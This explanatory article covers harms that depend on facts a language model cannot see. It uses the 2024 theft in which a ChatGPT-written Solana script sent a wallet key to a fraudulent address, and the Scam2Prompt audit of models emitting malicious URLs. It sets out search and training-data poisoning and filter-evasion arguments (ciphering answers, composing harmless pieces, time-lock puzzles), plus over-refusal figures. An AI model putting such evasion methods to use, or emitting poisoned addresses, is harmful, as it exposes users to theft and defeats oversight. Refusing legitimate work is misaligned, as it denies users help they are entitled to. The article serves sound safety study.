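# Harm that depends on facts a language model cannot see: when to verify, hedge or refuse

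## Text whose harm depends on facts outside it

Whether a text does harm can depend on an *outside fact*, meaning a fact that can't be learned from the text itself. An email asking a colleague to open a link is ordinary if the link leads to a shared document but fraudulent if it leads to a copy of the company's login page, even if the wording is identical. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, regularly encounter such cases because people ask them for emails, computer code, chemistry and financial advice, and a model often has only the text to go on.

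### The trading script of November 2024

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader who posts as "r_cky0" asked ChatGPT for a script that would buy tokens automatically. The trader later published the whole chat, which *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) goes through step by step. ChatGPT first wrote a script for Ethereum, but the trader wanted one for Solana, a different blockchain (the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency runs). ChatGPT then wrote a general Solana script that used a legitimate software library and left the trader to fill in the trading platform. Both scripts were harmless. Then the trader specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular site for launching and trading Solana tokens.

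Pump.fun has no official API through which other people's programs can place trades. ChatGPT's next script sent its orders to an outside service with an official-sounding Solana name, and each order included the private key to the trader's wallet. Anyone who has a wallet's private key can authorise payments from it and so empty it. The script had errors and did not run at first, but the trader got it working after several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT. Within 30 minutes of the run, the wallet's entire balance of about $2,500 was gone. According to heise online's German news report *ChatGPT*, this was the trader's main wallet and not a separate one for testing.

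If the address had belonged to an honest trading service, the script would have sent the key to a company that placed the order instead of to a thief. The rest of the script could have been identical. The harm depended on who controlled the address, and the address itself does not show that.

Still, part of the danger was visible in the script itself. As Chen and colleagues point out, no legitimate service asks for a private key. The user's own computer signs each transaction with the key and sends only the signature, which the service can check against a matching public key. A reader who knew this could have stopped the script without knowing anything about the address, because sending the key to any third party is a warning sign. Even if the recipient had been honest, a later break-in at that company could have exposed the key.

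A purer case came less than two weeks later. Programmers usually load packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by name from public stores. One package for Solana, web3.js, had about 400,000 downloads a week. According to CNCF TAG Security's incident record *Solana Web3.js*, attackers took over an account with publishing rights and on December 2, 2024 released two versions with hidden code for stealing private keys. A script that asked for the newest version could be safe one day and dangerous the next, even though its text had not changed. The package was genuine and its name was correct, so even a careful reader of the script would have found nothing wrong.

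### Where a model gets an address from

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each fragment that might come next. Its developers train it by running it over an enormous quantity of web pages, code and books, and adjusting the numbers inside the function so that the fragments that came next get higher probabilities. To answer a request, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. It produces a web address the same way, a few characters at a time, based on what fits the preceding text and without checking who owns the address.

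Training data also has an end date, and web addresses can change hands after it. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes a domain that had belonged to an arts charity and that the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg had all linked to. The charity closed, the domain now carries gambling content, and ChatGPT cited it in an answer about casinos. A model that learned of the charity's site in training cannot detect the change on its own.

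Developers work around the end date with tools. A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request in a set format; the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe models that can search the web, analyse files and run code in this way. A model gets current facts through tools, but tools can also bring in the trap, which is probably what happened to the trader.

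The early accounts blamed training instead. Azuma (2024) reported in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* that Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, called the theft "AI poisoning". Poisoning means planting corrupt material where it will end up in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues also present the theft as a training-data case. But an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the trader's screenshot includes a "sources" section, a sign that ChatGPT had searched the web before answering.

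The dates support the editor's account. CryptoSlate also reports, citing Yu, that the fraudulent domain was two months old. According to OpenAI's notes, the training data for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, ended in November 2023. GPT-4o could not have learned in training an address that nobody had yet registered, so the address came from search unless a different model with much more recent data wrote the script. The concern about training data doesn't depend on this theft, because Chen and colleagues' large audit found that models wrote malicious addresses without using search.

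Search was easy to exploit here because the attackers had written their pages to match the request. Chen and colleagues quote the fraudulent site's documentation, which offers to buy tokens on Pump.fun through Solana, nearly what the trader typed. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* traces the campaign further, to blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, all promoting the fake service. A search finds text that fits a question, whereas a *lookup* queries an outside source, such as a blocklist or a domain register, for one missing fact. A lookup of this domain's registration date would at least have shown that a supposedly established service was two months old.

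Many chatbots also have an *output filter*, a program that reads the model's answer and passes or blocks it without consulting anything else. The filter is often a smaller language model trained to sort acceptable text from unacceptable. If two copies of the trading script differ only in the address, the filter can block both because of the private key, or pass both. It can tell them apart only if something in the name looks wrong, or if the bad address was already notorious when the filter's makers trained it.

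### Facts about things, people and use

Outside facts come in three kinds: facts about something named in the text, about the person asking, and about how that person will use the answer. Someone would have to look in a different place for each kind.

Harm can depend on who controls a web address, package or account named in the text, and on what it contains today. There is often a public record of these facts. In July 2026 an attacker published a package posing as a developer kit for Pump.fun, one of 25 fakes in the same campaign. When installed, it searches the user's home folder for wallet files and secret keys. A script that loads this package looks ordinary. An entry in OSV, a public database of dangerous software, identifies the package as malicious (*Malicious code in @wagni_bot/pumpfun-sdk (npm)*, 2026), but checking the database helps only after the entry has appeared.

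Facts about the person asking include identity, professional licences and *authorisation*, which in security work means permission from a system's owner to test or attack it. There are records of these facts too, but employers, licensing bodies and system owners hold them, and a chatbot usually can't see them unless the user cooperates.

Facts about use cover purpose, quantity and timing. Buying a solvent by the drum can be a cause for concern even when buying a bottle for cleaning is not. A trader may be free to act on company news only after it is published. Orders and publication dates provide a record of quantity and timing, but purpose mostly leaves no record. It may not even be settled when the model answers, because people change their minds.

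When the harm depends on who uses a text or for what purpose, the text is usually *dual-use*, meaning that it is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora et al., 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for the intentional harmful reuse itself. The broader sense is closer to that in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), which gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers have good reason to ask this, but someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system could ask it in exactly the same words.

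Whether a text is harmful can depend on more than one kind of fact. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a phishing email, which lures its reader to a fraudulent page, is just a regular email. The malice is in the linked page, which the model never sees (a fact about a thing), and in what the sender means to do with the reader's password (a fact about use). A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

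### Innocent users and suspect users

The trading script and the phishing email look alike to the model because each contains an address whose destination it can't see. But the trader didn't know what was behind the address and would have welcomed any check, while a phisher knows what is behind the link because they put it there.

In the *innocent-user situation*, a third party has set a trap for the user. OpenAI (2025) includes this danger in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A third party may mislead an assistant into pursuing the wrong goal, for instance through instructions hidden in a website. A shopping example emerged in June 2026. Futurism's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending Scam Products* relays a finding by the scam-checking service Ask Silver that ChatGPT had recommended fake shops when asked for popular bags from the British retailer Russell & Bromley. The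 company had gone into administration that January and no longer had an official website, so fraudsters set up fake ones, much as others had exploited Pump.fun's missing API. OpenAI then removed the shops that Ask Silver had flagged from ChatGPT's search index, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*. The fix came late and covered only sites that somebody had reported, but it did not require knowing who the shoppers were or why they wanted a bag.

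In the *suspect-user situation*, the user may be the wrongdoer. Most people who ask such questions may well be honest, but dishonest users have good reason to sound honest too. Some safety systems try to infer a user's purpose from the conversation, but Wybitul objects that all of that evidence comes from the user, who can easily make it up. Looking up the address also does little good, because a phisher can choose a domain with a clean record, or leave the link out and add it later. Useful evidence is something the user can't produce alone, such as a licence that the issuing body confirms.

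A measure that helps in one situation can be useless in the other. Asking about the trader's motives would not have kept the key from the thief, because those motives were honest. A warning that the address might be fraudulent could have saved the trader $2,500, but a phisher would already know about the fraud.

### Text that is harmful whoever holds it

A model can judge some content without knowing any facts outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor give sexual material depicting children as their main example and say that models should refuse to produce it. OpenAI's rules make a similar distinction. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of the February 2025 version, sexual content involving minors is the only prohibited content, and a model may not rework it even when the user supplies it. Hazardous information is in a weaker category, "restricted", and a model may transform it when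 the user provides it.

Fewer outputs can be judged harmful without outside facts than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor originally gave intimate images made without the subject's consent as an example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model doesn't know whether the subject consented. They still think a developer can reasonably choose a blanket refusal to produce nudes, because it inconveniences honest users far less than a refusal to write emails would.

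From cases like these they conclude that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* rejects this as a general rule and argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two Solana incidents support the reply. The private key was in the script, so a model that never wrote such a line would have protected the trader without looking anything up. But only a check on the package itself could have caught the tampered versions of web3.js.

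### Verifying, hedging and refusing

When an outside fact is missing, a model or the company that runs it can verify, hedge or refuse. *Verifying* means obtaining the fact, by looking it up or asking for proof, before deciding what to answer. *Hedging* means answering without the fact but giving less detail, setting a condition, leaving a blank for the user to fill in or adding a warning. *Refusing* means declining the request or blocking the answer. Each response can go wrong by turning away a legitimate request (a *false refusal*) or letting a harmful answer through (a *missed harm*).

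For the trading script, verifying would have meant checking the address against a register or a blocklist before showing the code. Refusing would have meant declining to write any script that handed over a wallet's key. ChatGPT had in effect already hedged by leaving the trading platform blank in its second script for the trader to fill in. That version was safe but did not do what the trader wanted, and the trader asked for the missing part in the next message.

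## What can be decided from the text alone

A filter without access to an outside fact can still estimate how often texts like its input turn out to be harmful. That frequency limits how accurate the filter can be. Whether the filter should block a text depends on that frequency and on how bad it would be to block a harmless text or allow a harmful one.

### The lowest possible error rate

Let x be the text and w the outside fact, such as who controls a web address. Let h(x, w) equal 1 if the text does harm when the fact is w, and 0 otherwise. The filter receives x but not w, so it can at best compute p(x), the probability of harm given the text.

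Take a script that downloads a trading library from a web address, and suppose that in 4% of such cases the address belongs to a thief. A filter that passes the script is wrong 4% of the time, and one that blocks it is wrong 96% of the time. In general, passing x is wrong with probability p(x) and blocking it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). The filter has to do one or the other, so its error rate on x is at least the smaller of the two. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a mixture of two numbers is never below the smaller one. Averaging over all the texts that the filter meets gives a floor:

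lowest possible error rate = average of min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

Statisticians call this the Bayes risk. Rigollet and Weed (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, prove that no rule reading only x can have a lower error rate. They also show that if a rule departs from the best verdict on a text, its error rate on that text rises by |2p(x) − 1|. When p(x) is close to 1/2, a poor filter does almost as well as the best possible one, because both are wrong about half the time. The Bayes risk is never above 1/2, and it is zero when the text fully determines the answer, as LORIA's *The Bayes classifier* notes. Sexual material depicting children is one such case.

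The proof covers every function of the text, so it holds for a filter of any size or intelligence. A more capable filter can estimate p(x) more accurately and get closer to the floor, but can't go below it.

If its training data included reports that an address was malicious, a capable filter may have some information about w before it reads the script. So p(x) has to be worked out for a reader with that information. The information doesn't help with an address that a thief registered last week, and it can mislead when a trusted name becomes malicious, as when attackers took over the genuine web3.js package.

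### When blocking is worth its cost

The rule with the fewest errors can be a bad rule. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 of these scripts that it cannot distinguish, and 40 of them contain a malicious address. Passing them all stops none of the thefts, yet its error rate of 4% is the lowest any text-only filter could achieve.

What is missing is the cost of each kind of error. Let H be the cost of a missed harm and B the cost of a false refusal, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Passing a text then has an expected cost of p × H, because it goes wrong only if the text is harmful. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

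p × H > (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to p > B / (B + H).

If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false refusal (H = 100, B = 1), the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The scripts each have a 4% chance of being used for theft, so the filter should block them all. Passing all 1,000 gives a total loss of 40 × 100 = 4,000, while blocking them all gives 960 × 1 = 960. Blocking a random half gives 2,480 on average. The best available rule therefore turns away 960 honest users to stop 40 thefts, whereas a perfect lookup would avoid both kinds of error.

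This conclusion depends on the numbers. With 4% of the scripts malicious, passing them all would do less harm than blocking them all if a missed harm were less than 24 times as bad as a false refusal. With H at 100 but only 9 malicious scripts in the 1,000, passing them all would do as much harm as 900 false refusals, and blocking them all would cause 991 false refusals.

Banks face the same choice with card payments. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to decline a large payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the full amount, and approving an honest one earns it 2%. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $100 payment only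 if the chance is above about 15%. The same reasoning would justify a stricter filter for a script that handles someone's savings than for one that handles a test account.

The filter also needs the *base rate*, meaning the share of cases that are harmful before any check, which can be low. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a study in which AI models labelled whole conversations, gives a base rate of 0.88% for harassment in production traffic. With nothing else to go on, a filter should pass such conversations if H = 100, since 0.88% is just under the threshold, but block them if H = 120. Nobody can measure H precisely enough to be confident which side of the threshold a real system falls on.

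Training can also distort the estimate, because developers often train a filter on a much higher share of harmful texts than it will receive in use, to give it enough examples to learn from. Elkan derives the correction. Suppose a filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts gives a text a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 0.88% of real traffic is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of about 110, and the true chance is about 7%. That is still well above a 1% threshold, but a developer who took the 90% literally would badly misjudge how many honest users the filter was blocking.

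Anthropic chose a very low threshold when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. In the terms used here, H was enormous. Anthropic also said it had deliberately set its filters to trigger on some requests it knew were likely harmless. The question "What is protein?" triggered one, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Blocked questions went to a less capable model instead of going unanswered, so users lost less from each false refusal. This made B smaller, which lowers the threshold further.

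### Clues in the text

Blocking all 1,000 scripts is the best policy only because they look alike. Real texts often contain clues to the outside fact, such as an address that misspells a well-known company's name or a user's stated purpose. When p(x) varies from text to text, a filter can block some and pass others.

Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 addresses look odd and 35 of those are malicious. The other 940 look ordinary, and 5 of those are malicious. Then p is 58% for the odd addresses, far above the 1% threshold, and about 0.5% for the ordinary ones, below it. The filter should block the odd addresses and pass the ordinary ones.

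| Rule for the 1,000 scripts | Missed harms | False refusals | Total errors | Cost (H = 100, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 40 | 0 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Block all | 0 | 960 | 960 | 960 |
| Block only odd-looking addresses | 5 | 25 | 30 | 525 |

The clue cuts the loss almost in half and reduces the lowest achievable error rate from 4% to 3%. Most of the remaining loss comes from the five malicious addresses that look ordinary.

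A clue is useful only if it moves some texts across the threshold, and a weaker clue might not. If the odd-looking group contained only 20 of the malicious addresses, the ordinary-looking group would contain the other 20, and its p would be about 2%. Both groups would then be above the threshold, so the filter should block everything, just as it would without the clue.

Fable 5's biology filter shows how much a better reading of the text can achieve. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but did not publish how many harmful requests it missed. Questions about lab results or symptoms were easy to separate from dangerous work. The filter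 still blocked dual-use requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Clues can also become less reliable, because p(x) depends on who is currently sending such texts. A thief can register an official-sounding name, as the one behind the Solana trading service did. If stating a research purpose reliably gets a request through, dishonest users will state one more often, and the probability of harm given that wording will rise. A filter may therefore perform worse next year than its record on last year's traffic suggests.

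### Reading more than the answer

Developers can let a filter read extra material c, such as the user's request, the earlier conversation or the account's history, as well as the model's answer. The probability of harm then becomes p(x, c), and the floor becomes the average of min(p(x, c), 1 − p(x, c)). The floor can't rise, since the filter could ignore c, but it falls only if c adds enough information about w to change some verdicts. If c adds no information about w beyond what x provides, then p(x, c) = p(x) and the floor stays the same.

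The trader's own messages to ChatGPT, for example, would not have helped, because the trader didn't know who controlled the fraudulent domain. A phisher's conversation might reveal more. If someone asks how to copy a company's login page and then asks for an email from its "security team", the first request is evidence of what the email is for.

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that context can help considerably when it contains the missing information. An earlier system used one filter for requests and another that read answers in isolation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the second filter missed some harmful answers because their meaning was clear only alongside the request. They replaced both filters with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. Testers tried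 to get detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past each system. They found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. The failure counts are small, however, and the two systems protected different models. The new filter also cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues added filters that use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. These filters can bring a verdict closer to the floor, but they can't supply a fact about w that was absent from both the conversation and the model's training, because the model computes its activations from those two sources alone.

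The final design screens everything with a filter that needs little computation, then uses a more accurate one to examine whatever the first flags. A false alarm from the first filter uses a little extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so its threshold can be very low. The whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

Safeguards for deployed models now examine more than single answers. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse, and also uses separate classifiers, some of which read activations, and detection that runs after the conversation. It says that Astra's safeguards are better at using context from more than one conversation, and that the model itself responds more safely than its predecessor when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside a conversation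 and also reviews patterns of violations across an account.

Someone has to store account histories. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how Anthropic and security chiefs from a financial-sector group worked for months on who should hold these records and when a person may look at them. Under the resulting arrangement, customers can keep the activity data used to detect misuse in their own cloud storage.

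Most of this additional material comes from the user or the model, so it is more useful for judging a suspect user than for protecting an innocent one.

### Undecidable programs and harmless pieces

The floor comes from missing information. A filter can also fail when it has all the relevant information but can't compute what follows from it, or when it receives only one part of a harmful whole. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes both arguments.

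They distinguish two ways of judging a text. A syntactic rule checks for patterns, such as words on a banned list. A semantic rule checks meaning, such as whether a text explains how to commit a crime, or what a program would do when run. For programs, semantic rules are limited by Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. It states that if some programs have a given property of what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

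No checker can always tell whether a program would ever delete the user's files. For any program Q that leaves files alone, we can write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them only if Q finishes, so a checker that was always right would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. They argue that the problem remains hard in practice and point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a cautious filter could still pass only the programs it can prove safe and block the rest. It would miss no harm of the kind it checks for, but it would also block many safe programs.

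Their next theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It concerns filters that judge an answer by its meaning without seeing the request, and it makes two main assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its answer when a user asks for one.
- A transformed text is as impermissible as the original if the recipient knows how to reverse the transformation.

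The filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. By the theorem, a filter under these conditions must permit either every text or none.

To prove this, suppose some texts are permitted and others forbidden. Then some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. The permitted text the filter receives might be the result of that transformation, and the user might know how to reverse it. By the second assumption, the text should then be forbidden, which contradicts its being permitted.

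The theorem's weak point is that it forbids any text that might have a hidden meaning, however improbable. A filter that weighs consequences would use the probability of a hidden meaning, which for an ordinary recipe or poem is usually far below any sensible threshold. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the theorem doesn't strictly cover systems that read the request along with the answer. In one respect this result is more like the error floor than Rice's theorem, because the filter fails for lack of information about what the user knows how to decode.

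Filters are also vulnerable to composition, in which a user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something the filter would have blocked. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of malicious software made of functions that are each unremarkable. A filter may classify every piece correctly and still miss the harm, because only the combination is harmful. Pattern-matching rules are no less vulnerable to this than rules about meaning.

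The risk from combining permitted pieces depends on what the user already knows. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a person who could put the letters in the right order would already have the text. The paper therefore recommends assessing the risk case by case. A filter that reads account histories can catch some combinations, but only if the user requested the pieces through the same account. More broadly, the paper recommends treating misuse as a computer-security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. It also describes a much stricter option, in which the model accepts and produces only pre-approved texts, but this would take away most of the model's usefulness.

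### Filters weaker than the model

A second line of work studies what a filter can achieve when it has less computing power than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves several results using *time-lock puzzles*, which seal a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the standard version, opening the puzzle means squaring a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that everyone else has to do the steps one after another.

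The main theorem concerns filters that read the user's request, and it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is then a model and a source of harmful requests that lead the model to give harmful answers. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these harmful requests from the innocent ones.

"Significantly faster" has a technical meaning here. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model has a running time of t and the filter has t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2, a model that takes a trillion steps would have a filter limited to a million. A filter that uses a tenth as much computation as its model doesn't clearly meet the theorem's condition, because the gap is much smaller. Ball and colleagues still draw the broad lesson that developers should spend at least as much computing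 power on safety as on capability.

Another theorem covers filters that read both the request and the answer, including filters that run for longer than the model. It adds a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, which represents what happens when the answer is used in the world. For any model that gives safe answers, there is a measure of harm and a second model, about as fast, whose answers are harmful by that measure. No efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, because using an answer in the world can involve far more computation than the filter can do. Unlike Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about transformed texts, this one doesn't require the model and the user to share a secret.

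These theorems show only that some models defeat every sufficiently weak filter, and those models may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, reporting that any safety system with fewer resources than its model will always have vulnerabilities. Ball and colleagues accept in the first version of their paper that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They answer that cryptographic weaknesses have looked artificial before and later become real, and give the example of a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts in which thieves stole more than $60 million. Even one such model matters to an outside auditor, who can't see inside a company's model and so needs a filter that works for every model.

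The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments with 1,097 known attack prompts and two small public filters. Of these prompts, 34% got past one filter and 79% got past the other. These figures show that the two filters were weak, but they don't test the theorem, because a filter can miss an attack through poor training as easily as through lack of computing power. By contrast, testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' final system, and none found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. That result is compatible with the theorems, which don't establish how hard it is to find a weakness in any particular system.

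More computing power would weaken these limits but would not lower the error floor. A filter with unlimited power could open any time-lock puzzle, so Ball and colleagues' proofs would no longer apply to it. It could also determine what any program with finite memory does on a given input, by running the program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But given the 1,000 identical scripts, it still could not determine which 40 addresses belonged to thieves. Its best policy would still be to block all 1,000 scripts, 960 of them wrongly.

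## How models come to write malicious web addresses and package names

A model can give a user a malicious address that a fraudster put on the web and the model learned in training. A model can also invent a plausible address or package name that nobody owns, which an attacker then registers. Both can happen when an honest user asks an ordinary question.

### From a fake service to a model's answer

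Chen and colleagues report that the fraudsters who emptied the trader's wallet in 2024 promoted their fake Solana service on sites that programmers trust, including Stack Exchange, Medium, Postman and the code-sharing site GitHub. Netcraft found several GitHub accounts with full biographies, profile pictures and a believable coding history, all sharing a trading bot that contained the fraudulent address. At least five programmers had copied the code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of the use of AI coding tools.

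AI developers gather training text from sites like these. Training on the fake documentation makes a model more likely to produce the address after words such as "Solana", "buy" and "Pump.fun". When someone later asks for a script in similar words, the model may include that address, especially if no honest service has published a competing one. Nothing in the code shows that the address came from a throwaway account. The problem gets worse when developers next collect data, because they will also gather the five victims' projects, which contain the thief's address.

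A search engine can delist a page once somebody reports it, but a trained model keeps what it learned even after the page has disappeared from the web. Developers may also train later models on old copies of the data. They can try to weaken a particular association with further training, a technique known as machine unlearning, but they have to know which address to target. Fraudsters can also change domains, and by August 2025 the Solana service was running under a slightly different one.

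Since the trader's script probably got its address from search, testing the training route requires models without a search tool.

### The Scam2Prompt audit

Chen and colleagues built such a test, Scam2Prompt, and presented the final version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They began with two public blocklists, from the wallet maker MetaMask and the security firm PhishFort, which together held about 307,000 addresses. Most of the sites were dead or unreadable, but a program could still collect text from 28,570 pages.

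A language model then read each page and wrote coding requests that seemed likely to lead another model to that page. Each request had to be short and use the page's distinctive keywords. One asked for code to automate check-in for an international flight through a service named Skyroutez. Another asked for a tool to list top-rated Mac applications from a particular download site. Three models wrote 265,114 requests this way.

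Each request went to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. Software extracted every web address from the roughly one million programs they returned and sent them to three detection services, ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. A program counted as malicious if any of the three flagged an address in it.

On average, 4.2% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.2% to 5.9% depending on which model wrote the requests and which answered them. The researchers had set the models to pick the most probable fragment each time. With more randomness, the rates for the two OpenAI models were still between 4.2% and 5.1%.

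The detection services may keep flagging an honest site after its owner has recovered it from hijackers, and they miss scams that nobody has reported yet. Treating a single flag as sufficient catches more scams but also raises more false alarms. Some of the flagged domains were live but missing from the original blocklists, and MetaMask's maintainers confirmed and added 62 of them. Since the four models' training data ended no later than August 2024, Chen and colleagues infer that these sites had probably been active for more than a year.

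Every request behind the 4.2% figure came from a scam page and repeated its vocabulary, so the figure applies to subjects where scammers are already active. The risk is much lower for ordinary programming requests, such as asking for a sorting function.

It is also unclear how many of the addresses the models had learned from their training data. Chen and colleagues treat the results as evidence that the data was contaminated, because all four models wrote addresses at the same 2,029 malicious domains. The models came from three companies that had collected their data separately, so the shared source would be the public web. But the requests often named the fake service, and a model can turn a name into an address by following the usual conventions.

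The paper's worked example could have happened this way. The request was for a script to use a Bitcoin-mixing service, and it gave the service's name with the ".io" ending. All four models wrote an address at that domain, most by putting "api" in front of the name. Grok Code Fast 1, which received the same request later, labelled its address "Assumed API base URL" in a code comment. The four models also had far fewer full addresses in common (1,119) than domains, as one would expect if they often made up the details.

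The user is in the same danger whether the model reproduced the address from its training data or assembled it, but the remedies differ. Removing scam pages from the training data would not stop a model from building a malicious address from the user's own words.

### A stress test for newer models

To test newer models, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from the 3,150 requests, about 1.2% of the total, for which all four original models had written malicious code. They took all 1,159 that mentioned no known scam address, plus a random 400 that did. Three reviewers then removed 182 that were not really coding requests, which left 1,377. About half concern cryptocurrency and related services. The others cover online shops, travel, investment and collecting data from websites.

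Seven models released in 2025 then answered the benchmark:

| Model | Malicious programs, as a share of all requests | Requests declined | Malicious share of completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
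| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from refusing requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, 22.3% of its programs were malicious, compared with 25.6% of GPT-5's, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering some requests with prose instead of code also slightly improved GPT-5's overall result.

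The reviewers had judged every request to be ordinary development work, so the refusals denied people help with legitimate tasks. If the 553 requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro declined would have gone wrong as often as the ones it completed, about 123 refusals prevented a malicious program and 430 denied someone a clean one. Refusing was then worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a false refusal, as a stolen wallet surely is. The declined requests may also have been riskier than average, since the model refused 51% of requests that named a known scam site and 37% of the rest. Still, writing the script with the address left blank would have avoided the danger without turning anyone away.

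Chen and colleagues chose these requests because four earlier models had all failed on them, so the percentages measure how often newer models fail on the hardest cases, not in everyday use. They warn against reading the figures as everyday rates. Comparing the benchmark's 47.3% with the 4.2% from the main audit would make newer models look more than ten times worse only because the benchmark uses harder requests.

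The benchmark includes only requests that GPT-4o had failed on, but when the researchers ran them again in November 2025, it failed on 50%. They suggest that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. Part of the drop may also come from how the requests were chosen. Hosted models don't always give the same answer twice, so some requests will have been included because GPT-4o happened to fail on them the first time.

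*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of malicious-code tests, gives older figures for this benchmark, 1,559 prompts and rates of 12.7% to 43.8%, which come from an earlier version of the paper. The difference in size between the two versions is exactly the 182 requests that the reviewers removed.

### Why content filters pass these addresses

Chen and colleagues next ran three widely used filters over the malicious programs. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, using a safety model derived from Meta's Llama Guard family, caught eight programs in all, between 0 and 0.7% depending on which model had written the code. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.4%. When the team also gave the filters the user's request, OpenAI's service flagged 6 programs and Llama Guard 3 flagged 517, about 15%.

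These filters sort text into categories such as violence, self-harm, fraud and malware. If a script fetches flight details from a malicious web address and prints them, nothing in its text fits those categories, because the address is the only harmful part and it looks like any other.

Chen and colleagues added a category for scam services and websites to the instructions for NeMo's safety model, but the category didn't identify which addresses were scams. The model caught eight programs and flagged all of them for criminal planning rather than under the new category.

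Llama Guard may have scored better partly because it reacted to the subject of the code. It also flagged 88 of the 1,377 requests, although people had judged all of them innocent, and some of the requests concerned suspicious-sounding services such as Bitcoin mixers. Judging how well the filter separates bad addresses from good ones would require a count of the clean programs it would have flagged.

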